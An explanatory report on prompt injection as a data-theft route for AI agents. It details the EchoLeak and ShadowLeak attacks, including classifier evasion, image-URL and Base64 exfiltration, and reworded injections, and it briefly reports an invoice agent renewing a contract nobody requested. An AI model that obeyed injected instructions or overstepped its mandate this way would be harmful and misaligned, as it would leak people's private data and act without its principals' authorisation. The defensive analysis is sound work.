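# Prompt injection as a route for data theft, and why output filtering is a privacy control

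## AI agents, hidden instructions and the security perimeter

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, and the model may follow them as though the software's owner or user had given them. Many such systems are now agents, which are language models connected to data and tools so that they can pursue a goal on someone's behalf. An agent that reads a stranger's email can often also read its user's private files and send messages. An instruction in the email can therefore cause the agent to send those files to the attacker, who never has to guess a password or break into a server. One defence is output filtering, which means checking everything an agent sends out before it takes effect. Organisations usually treat output filtering as a security measure, but it is also a privacy control because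 the data at stake often describe people outside the exchange, such as a hospital's patients or a company's staff.

### What an agent does

The idea of an AI agent goes back to the 1950s and, in its loosest sense, includes even automatic email replies, according to *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. The term now refers more narrowly to a system that carries out a user's task without the user or the designer specifying the steps. In Berrick's example, a business asks for a six-month sales forecast for its main product. The agent may start by retrieving two years of past sales figures, then turn to other documents if the figures are missing or contain errors.

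*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes a loop in which the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. The action is typically a tool call, which is structured text where the model names a function (such as searching the mailbox, opening a page or sending a message) and fills in the details. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as more text. The user sees few of these steps. Many agents also keep a memory, so something an agent read in one session can reappear in a later one.

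Agents tend to be most useful where the data are most sensitive. Berrick compares them with human assistants, who are useful because they handle a person's email, calendar or finances, and who must see this information to do so.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), identifies three parties who steer an agent: the developers who build it, the team that configures and deploys it, and the user who sets its objectives. Prompt injection lets an unauthorized party steer it as well.

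### One stream of text

A language model works from its context window, which Anthropic's developer documentation (*Context windows*) defines as all the text the model can reference when it generates a response, a "working memory" separate from its training data. An agent's window holds the developer's standing rules, the user's request, the model's own earlier reasoning and the results of tool calls, including the text of any email or web page the agent opens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what the model receives as "a single continuous stream of tokens", where tokens are words and fragments of words.

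Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as the system's rules, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. The tags also indicate authority, with system rules taking priority over the user's instructions. The model should use tool output, including any email or web page the agent has fetched, as information but not follow it as instructions.

Role tags sit in the same stream as all the other text, and they constrain a model only as far as it has been trained to follow them. To test how far that is, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigned to each token, using identical passages that differed only in their tags. They then tagged an entire short conversation about gardening as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average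 probability of 85 per cent to reasoning and only 2 per cent to user text, which showed that style had overridden the tags. That case study used one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found that style dominated in other models as well.

Older software separates instructions from data more reliably. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field of a web form, such as the name field, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the name to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A database engine processes instructions and data differently, while a model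 only predicts the next token from the text so far, whoever wrote it.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. The AEPD notes that the attacker may be a legitimate user who wants the agent to ignore the organisation's policies.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the agent places instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the injector as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The attacker can write the instructions in white text on a white background or put them in a page's hidden code, so a person who opens the same document does not notice them. If the agent processes incoming mail automatically, the user does not have to click on anything for the attack to work.

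In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated contained a different instruction. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Developers were building prompts by appending the user's text to a fixed instruction, and the model could not reliably distinguish the two. That same week, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work. People quickly got it to recite its own instructions and, in one case, to make a comic threat against the president. Willison at first hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' existing architecture.

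In those early cases the attacker was also the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user writes the malicious instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat could then read whatever page a user had open in the browser, and they found that invisible text on the page could steer it. Attackers could also email instructions to someone whose assistant reads the mail, or trick users into pasting them in. The paper predicted that assistants would read such an email, look up personal data and send it on. Researchers have since demonstrated this on a commercial product, in a 2025 attack they named EchoLeak.

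### The security perimeter

Most organisations protect their data with a security perimeter that separates trusted systems from outsiders. Logins identify users, permissions limit what each user can access, and network rules restrict connections between systems.

| Part of the perimeter | The question it settles |
|---|---|
| Login (authentication) | Who is this? |
| Permissions (authorisation) | May this account open this file or use this function? |
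| Firewall | May these two machines connect, and by this route? |
| Mail scanning | Does this message carry malware or come from a forged or known fraudulent sender? |
| Link scanning | Does this address lead to a site with a record of fraud or malware? |

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares a security perimeter to an airport checkpoint. Once passengers pass through, they can move around the gate area, where everyone is treated as trusted. An attacker who gets past the checkpoint can do the same. To address this, zero trust moves the checks as close as possible to each file or service, repeats them for new requests and grants the least access the task needs.

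Zero trust shrinks the trusted area, and an agent with fewer permissions can expose less data. The checks still concern the requester's identity, the device's state and the access rules. They do not examine the text that prompted an authorised account to make the request, so they can approve requests from a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf.

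### Output, and the people in the data

Exfiltration is the transfer of data to someone who is not entitled to it. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) quotes NIST's definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". With agents, it helps to focus on the recipient, because the account that sends the data and the tool that transmits it may both have permission to do so.

The established protection is data-loss prevention (DLP), which uses tools that find sensitive data in files or traffic and block, mask or report its transfer. The term is older than AI agents, and the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines it to include procedures as well as technical mechanisms. Output filtering can include DLP tools, but it starts with the agent and everything the agent sends out.

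"Output" here covers every outbound effect, including the answer on the screen, the links and images that the user's program may load with it, the words the agent enters into a public search engine, and the message it sends to a colleague. The AEPD calls the use of tools and internet services "de facto partial outputs" and warns that both the user and the organisation may fail to notice them. In one of its examples, an agent arranging an employee's business trip contacts hotels, checks transport routes and buys tickets, so several companies receive parts of the itinerary before the employee receives the plan.

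Lahjouji and Colaco argue that when a model only answered questions, a developer could protect privacy in one place, by filtering the final answer. An agent can disclose data earlier, in a database query or a tool call, or later, through a note it has written to memory. "Output filtering" also has a narrower meaning in security. NIST's similarly named control, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-15 Mappings*, covers detecting unexpected content, such as the results of an SQL injection, and preventing its display. A check limited to what an agent displays would miss an email that the agent sent while preparing its answer.

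The data subject is the person whom personal data describe, who is not always the user. The AEPD points out that an agent with access to a mailbox handles data about its user and other people who appear in the messages. Those people may never have used the agent and may not know that it exists.

### The HR officer's assistant

Suppose an HR officer has an AI agent with permission to search her mailbox, open web pages and send mail in her name. Her mailbox holds an employee's sick note, with a name, a diagnosis and the dates of absence. The employee sent the note to HR to explain the absence and has never used the agent.

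The company is also hiring. One applicant's email contains an ordinary covering letter and, in text that the officer cannot see, an instruction for any AI system that processes the message. The instruction is to look for health information about staff and pass it to the applicant. The officer asks her assistant to summarise the day's applications. When the assistant opens the email, its context window holds the company's rules, the officer's request and the applicant's instruction. The sick note is not in the window yet, but the assistant has permission to fetch it.

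Real cases come close to this one. David C illustrates indirect injection with a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate, though the candidate wants an interview rather than anyone's data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a closer example, a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported to the company. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but it includes a request to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The attack worked in half of the trials with one specific user request. OpenAI finds that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of manipulation used in phishing and telephone fraud, more than blunt commands.

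OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For the HR officer's AI assistant, any email from a stranger is a possible source. Its sinks include opening web pages and sending mail in her name.

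## How data leaves without an intrusion

### The confused deputy

The HR officer's assistant is a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

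Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because customers had good reasons to use them, and a list of forbidden files would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file. In his analysis, the underlying fault was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and Tymshare's permission on the directory, and could not indicate which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later defined the problem formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related it to information-flow integrity,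 which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted operations.

Tymshare's compiler had two known jobs, so a programmer could at least hope to attach the right authority to each. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it goes, based on whatever text is in its context window. When the HR assistant opens the sick note, it uses authority the officer gave it, the same authority it would use if she had asked about sick leave herself. The applicant supplies only text. The mail server can confirm that the assistant may read the message, but it has no way to check whether the assistant is reading it for the officer or for the applicant.

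Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents as well. They should help when someone can list in advance the few files a task needs, but they help less when a user hands over a whole mailbox because she does not know which messages will matter.

The same gap can appear without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI advises security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions the organisation has authorised, and that they must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

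### EchoLeak

EchoLeak exploited this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams that thousands of companies had installed. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found EchoLeak and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context window. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, the attacker just had to send one email.

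The email first had to pass the company's mail scanning, but it contained no malware or known fraud to detect. The attacker could send it from any address, so there was no need to forge one. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that a text-only message would reach the inbox.

Copilot then had to retrieve this email while the employee was asking about something else. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers and look for passages with numbers close to the question's. A short email would match only a narrow range of questions, so the researchers wrote a long one, which the system would split into chunks. They gave each part a heading on a common workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Copilot's permission check, the control at this stage, limits the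 search to material the employee may read, so it allowed the email because it was in her own inbox.

Microsoft also ran classifiers meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers evaded them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. An email that asks its reader to gather information looks like a lot of ordinary office mail. Ravia notes that there are few good examples of real injections to train a classifier on.

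Once in the context window, the attacker's text instructed the model to add the most sensitive information there to the end of a web address. The attacker did not need to know what the company's secrets were, because the model selected them. Everything in the window was exposed, including earlier messages in the conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched to answer the question. File permissions no longer protected those documents, because Copilot had already retrieved them on the employee's behalf.

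Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attacker got the data out through the answer on the employee's screen. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that programs convert into formatted text, links and images. Microsoft had anticipated this route and used a filter to remove links to outside sites. The filter caught links in the usual format, in which the address comes directly after the link's text, but missed a less common format that puts the address on a separate line.

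A link would have required the employee to click, so the researchers used the same overlooked format for an image. A browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page, and it sends each image's full address to the server named in that address. Here the address contained the stolen data, so the server received the data whether or not it returned an image.

The attack also had to get past a content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load a page's images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused the request. But the list allowed every address under Microsoft's SharePoint and Teams domains. The researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that needed no invitation. The browser requested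 an image from Teams, Teams passed the request to the attacker's server, and the data appeared in that server's log.

Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an open redirect, meaning one that sends the browser on to another site. According to Ravia, however, the browser would not have followed a redirect when it expected an image, and the Microsoft service made the outside request itself. The difference affects what the employer could have noticed, because on Ravia's account a company firewall would have recorded an employee's browser connecting to Microsoft, which is routine in an office that uses Microsoft's software.

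The email also included an instruction to its recipient never to refer to it, "for compliance reasons", and Copilot followed it by leaving the email out of the sources it cited. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen something like a broken link or image.

Microsoft registered the EchoLeak flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the industry's standard severity scale. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5, or high, from NIST's vulnerability database. The scores differ partly over "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component harms resources that a different security authority controls. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak crossed this security boundary, but NIST disagreed.

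Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and took about five months in all to fix the flaw (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss considered this very long and attributed it partly to the problem's novelty. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June.

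Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. No theft is known, so EchoLeak is evidence only of what an attacker could have done to a commercial product. Customers would have had trouble checking for theft themselves because the attack left little for them to see. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describe two later Copilot flaws that could also disclose information through injected commands. They scored 9.3 and 7.1, and neither is known to have been exploited.

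### ShadowLeak

In EchoLeak, the first outbound request came from the employee's browser, where a stricter content policy would have blocked it. An attack on ChatGPT in the same year could not be blocked this way. *ShadowLeak*, a report by the network security company Radware, describes this attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. A user can connect the agent to a Gmail account and let it search the web in the same task.

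Radware's test closely resembles the HR officer's situation, and the attacker's email appears to be the restructuring message that OpenAI later reproduced. The user's inbox held that email and a genuine HR message containing an employee's name and address. The user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. The agent read both messages, then opened a URL on the attacker's server with the employee's details added to it. It did not ask the user to confirm, and nothing about the request appeared on screen.

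The researchers needed several attempts to make the agent send personal data to an outside address. It refused plain instructions to do so, and it also refused when they presented the transfer as the user's own request. At one point it treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. They made progress after learning the name of the agent's browsing tool and telling the agent to use it, and to try again if the connection failed. Even then, it often left out the personal data. The attack worked when they told the agent to convert the data to Base64 first, supposedly for security. Base64 rewrites data as a string of ordinary characters that anyone can convert back, so it offers no protection. According to Radware, the model converted the data without refusing, and the layer that made the web request received only a harmless-looking string.

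Radware reports that the attack succeeded in all of its repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. OpenAI put the success rate at 50%. The figures may differ because they come from different versions of the email or the product. Either rate is high enough for an attacker who can send as many emails as they like.

The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's cloud, so it never passed through the customer's own equipment, where its web gateway, browser policies and laptop-monitoring software operate. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT limited the sites from which it would display images. In EchoLeak, the customer's network could at least have logged a connection to Microsoft when the data left. Here it could log nothing but the user's ordinary ChatGPT session, and only OpenAI could have stopped the transfer.

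Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* notes that Radware confirmed the attack no longer worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the fix targeted the way data got out by stopping ChatGPT from adding anything to an address it had been given, and that the same researcher soon got round this rule with an attack called ZombieAgent.

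### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that any agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker can influence, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data. He lists more than a dozen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to GitLab's and GitHub's tools in 2025, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

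A vendor can do that only for tool combinations it controls. Many users now assemble their own through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and may combine a tool that reads private files with one that reads public web pages. Sometimes a single tool has both kinds of access. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also publish proposed changes, and an attacker could then read whatever the agent had copied into them.

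Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list of three properties into a design rule. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (such as by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally. Meta advises that, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must approve its actions.

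The HR assistant has all three. Removing any one prevents the applicant from getting the sick note, but each removal has a different drawback.

| Condition removed | Change to the assistant | What becomes of the hidden instruction | What the officer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | It can open the application in hand and nothing else | The assistant may look for health information but finds none | Help that draws on the rest of her mail |
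| Untrusted content | It reads only mail from colleagues | The instruction never reaches the context window | Summaries of applications |
| A way out | It cannot load outside pages, links or images, and sends mail only with her approval | The assistant may find the sick note but cannot pass it on | Time, since she must read each message before it goes |

The requirement in each row is stricter than it may look. Keeping the assistant out of the staff files doesn't remove all the private data. If the assistant reads the whole folder of applications in one session, an instruction hidden in one of them can make it collect the other candidates' addresses and employment histories. Mail from colleagues is safer than mail from strangers, but a colleague may forward an applicant's letter with the hidden text still in it.

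The easiest condition to misjudge is whether the system has a way to send data out. EchoLeak used an image to get data out of Copilot, which an administrator could reasonably have thought had no way to reach an outsider because it could not send email. Meta's suggestion to let an email agent write only to trusted recipients can also fail. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a flaw from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The user was a trusted recipient, but the messages could contain external images, and loading these sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message.

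Meta's rule also depends on what counts as a session. Under the rule, a new session starts with a fresh context window, and an agent can change its combination partway through. An agent might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That order works because the agent can no longer send data out when it reads private data, even if it has already read injected text. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, the designer would have to count that memory as a source of both private data and untrusted content.

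Meta acknowledges that approval can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it, as the HR officer might well do with her thirtieth routine message of the day. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, nevertheless called the rule the best practical advice then available. He welcomed the addition of changing state because his own three conditions cover only data theft. Soon afterwards, posting as simonw (2025) in an online discussion of his article, he objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe. An agent with no private data can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it act. The objection does not matter for data theft alone, because an agent cannot leak private data it has no access to.

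Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, since an agent that cannot read private data or outside content is much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, is based on the same reasoning.

### Whether anyone breached the perimeter

People who describe these attacks often say that nobody broke in, which is accurate as a description of the way in. Neither attack involved a stolen password, malware or an account with more permissions than its owner should have had. Ravia compares this to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it, so that a user with few privileges can reach protected files through it. In the same way, the attacker's email had no rights inside the company but reached the data through a model that did.

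If a perimeter includes rules about what may leave, EchoLeak did get through a hole in one on the way out. It depended on two ordinary defects, a link filter that missed one format and a content security policy that trusted a service able to forward requests anywhere. Ravia describes the chain as a mix of traditional and AI vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral match each step to NIST's catalogue of security controls, and place the image and the Teams request under "boundary protection" and "information flow enforcement". An engineer could have closed the hole and kept the data inside without solving prompt injection.

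Researchers reported a similar vulnerability at Salesforce in September 2025. In the ForcedLeak attack, which Willison includes in his collection, hidden instructions arrived through a sales enquiry form, and the agent's reply sent customers' email addresses out in an image request. Salesforce's content policy still allowed requests to a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data there.

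ShadowLeak did not need a forgotten domain or a forwarding service. The researchers had to overcome the model's resistance and some inconsistent restrictions on suspicious addresses, but the browsing tool's normal job was to open web pages, and it could open the attacker's. Attackers can therefore use conventional defects to send data through routes a vendor has tried to close, but they do not need those defects when the vendor has left a route open for the agent's own work.

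The other objection is that an attack that "bypasses the perimeter" defeats only an outdated design, because security architects had abandoned the single boundary for zero trust years earlier. This is partly right, since a company that follows NIST's zero trust guidance will give the HR assistant fewer permissions.

Zero trust would not necessarily have stopped either attack, because both agents read only what their users' permissions allowed. OpenAI proposes going further by giving the agent short-lived credentials tied to a particular task. This would protect the sick note in the HR example. A credential for summarising the day's applications need not give access to a message about an employee's health, so a request for that message would fail however persuasive the applicant's instruction was.

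Limiting the agent's credential to its task would not have prevented ShadowLeak. The user had asked the agent to check every source that could supply information about a new-employee process, so the agent had a legitimate reason to read the HR message containing the name and address. It acted improperly when it then sent those details to the attacker's server. The customer's own zero-trust system could have approved or refused the connection between ChatGPT and the mailbox, but it could not control that later request, which went from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker.

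An outsider can obtain private data without gaining access to it directly, even when every access control works correctly. In its guide, OpenAI reaches a related conclusion about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before the agent sends a reply does not undo its reading of the records or prevent disclosure by another permitted path. OpenAI therefore recommends both limiting what the agent can read and using controls that keep sensitive data from unapproved destinations.

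## Whether models can be made to ignore injected instructions

If a model reliably ignored instructions in the material it reads, the applicant's hidden text would do nothing, and the HR officer's employer would have much less reason to check what her assistant sends out. The value of an output check therefore depends partly on how often injections still succeed. Developers cut that rate sharply in 2026, but it still varies widely with the model, the wording of the attack and the number of tries.

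### Defences at the model

The main defence is to train a model on many examples in which a web page or email contradicts the user, and reward it for carrying out the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version "model hardening". The company used an automated attacker to generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore them and finish the original task.

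OpenAI now trains attacking and defending models together. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that sends an attack, examines the response and tries again. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a genuine failure. The defending models are rewarded for resisting attacks and for completing their tasks, because a model rewarded only for resisting could score well by refusing all work. OpenAI found that models trained this way did not refuse more legitimate requests.

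This kind of training relies on future attacks resembling those the developer has found. An early version of GPT-Red found a technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The name suggests that the injected text imitates a model's own reasoning, which would exploit the kind of confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The technique worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only after further training, when OpenAI already knew what to train against.

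Developers can also mark untrusted text by placing it in a separate input channel or by reminding the model that the text contains no valid instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* calls such reminders "security thought reinforcement" and lists them among Gemini's defences. Marking works only if the model gives the mark more weight than the text itself, and the role-tag experiments showed that models sometimes give the text more weight.

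An injection classifier is a separate model that inspects incoming content and flags or removes suspected attacks. It relies on attacks looking different from legitimate text, and EchoLeak's email did not. Google uses classifiers, but it also removes suspicious links and asks users for confirmation. Those two measures would still apply if the model had already begun following the attacker's instruction.

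### Attackers who adapt

Many early tests of these defences used a fixed list of known attacks, so they measured resistance to attackers who did not know the defence was there. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke twelve published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

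Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* also argues for testing with strong attacks, because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. In one of Google's methods, an attacking model proposes an injection and uses a probability score from the target to improve it. The finished injection must extract private information from conversations the attacker has never seen, which is harder than provoking a bad response of any kind.

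Adaptive attacks were still very effective in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Google DeepMind tested one that generates many injections, discards the failures and develops the promising ones. It needs no knowledge of the model's internal workings. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

Since then, developers have made adaptive attackers part of training, and their published results have improved, most clearly at OpenAI. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of unfamiliar scenarios against GPT-5.1. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, gives a rate of 0.21%. The last two figures are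 comparable because both are averages over attempts, but the 84% is a share of scenarios and can't be compared directly with them.

OpenAI trained Astra against the same family of attackers that it used in this test. Gray Swan, a security company, provides a better check. It collects attacks in public competitions and runs them against new models. It keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers cannot train on them.

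| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Did the attacker adapt to this model? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Yes, an automated attacker | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | No, attacks collected by April 2026 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, same attacks | 15 | No | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | No | 2.0% |
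| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 15 | No | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 15 | No | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 15 | No | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan, December 2026 | 15 | No | 94.3% |

The Claude figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which draws on Anthropic's system card. The previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% on the same test. Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The December results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. iAfrica places Anthropic's models close behind the two Gemini models. Gray Swan has updated its attacks during the year, so small differences between rows from different months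 mean little.

The gap between the bottom two rows and the rest matters far more. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hospital might well choose one to keep patient records on its own servers, but most attackers would then succeed against its agent within fifteen tries unless the hospital added its own defences.

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that an adaptive attacker with more time had a success rate of 0.41% against the model in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the model resisted the attacks in almost all of them, but if it is a share of attempts, as many as 82% of scenarios could have contained at least one success. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that robustness to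 indirect injection improved again in the next version.

Longer tasks may give attackers more room than these tests do. The security vendor PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It calls this the only known benchmark to break Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, but its emphasis on long tasks is reasonable, because an agent that reads fifty documents gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction than one that reads a single page.

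### The same request in different words

A model that resists every obvious attack can still fail when someone rewords the request. Rahman and Kim (2026) measured this in *The Framing Gap* with a deliberately simple agent. They gave it a made-up session token and told it to send the token only to one trusted address. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the attacker controlled only that page. The agent's only decision was whether to finish or to post data to an address. Rahman and Kim ran each test with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the token secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

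OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials of ten kinds of plainly worded attack, including hidden HTML, fake policy notices and appeals to urgency. Later attacks presented the leak as a routine technical step. One page stated that the agent's output needed an "integrity signature" containing the token, and gpt-4o added the token to the end of its summary every time. It also leaked every time a page presented the token as a configuration value. A page using an outside address that resembled the trusted one succeeded in 70% of trials.

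| Model | Plain attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| qwen2.5:7b | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| llama3.1:8b | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| gemma2:9b | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| mistral:7b | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The right-hand column pools results from eight pages, one of which kept the plain wording for comparison. When the researchers repeated the gpt-4o test with the same pages, the pooled rate was 31.9%, so the exact figure varies between runs.

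The confidentiality rule had little effect on whether attacks succeeded. Rahman and Kim deleted it to test whether the reworded attacks had worked by overcoming the model's commitment to secrecy. Plain attacks still failed every time, and the reworded ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, not much more than before. The model seems to have ignored the plain requests because they looked unrelated to its task, and followed the reworded ones because they looked like part of it.

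A stricter rule, which listed the forbidden actions and said the agent must not transmit the token "in any form", prevented leaks in all 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list but removed that phrase, the leak rate rose to 48.8%. A company that relied on such a rule would have little warning that a small edit had disabled it.

Rahman and Kim tested two model-side defences on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and neither came close to stopping it from leaking data. With no defence, the model leaked in 21.2% of reworded trials. It leaked in 38.8% when the web page was put in a separate input channel, and in 32.5% with SecAlign, a published method that trains a model to disregard instructions in that channel. Each figure comes from a single run, so they are poor evidence that the defences made the leaks worse. SecAlign did work against a standard attack that told the model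 to ignore its instructions and print a phrase. The undefended model complied in all twenty trials and the SecAlign model in none. But SecAlign's training had not carried over to a tool-using agent and an unfamiliar kind of request.

A separate detector did much better. The researchers used gpt-4o-mini only to check whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret, and it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. They regard this as an upper bound because their prompt described the attack in advance. Still, it is surprising and useful that a model that leaks secrets in most of these trials can recognise the same pages when that is its only task.

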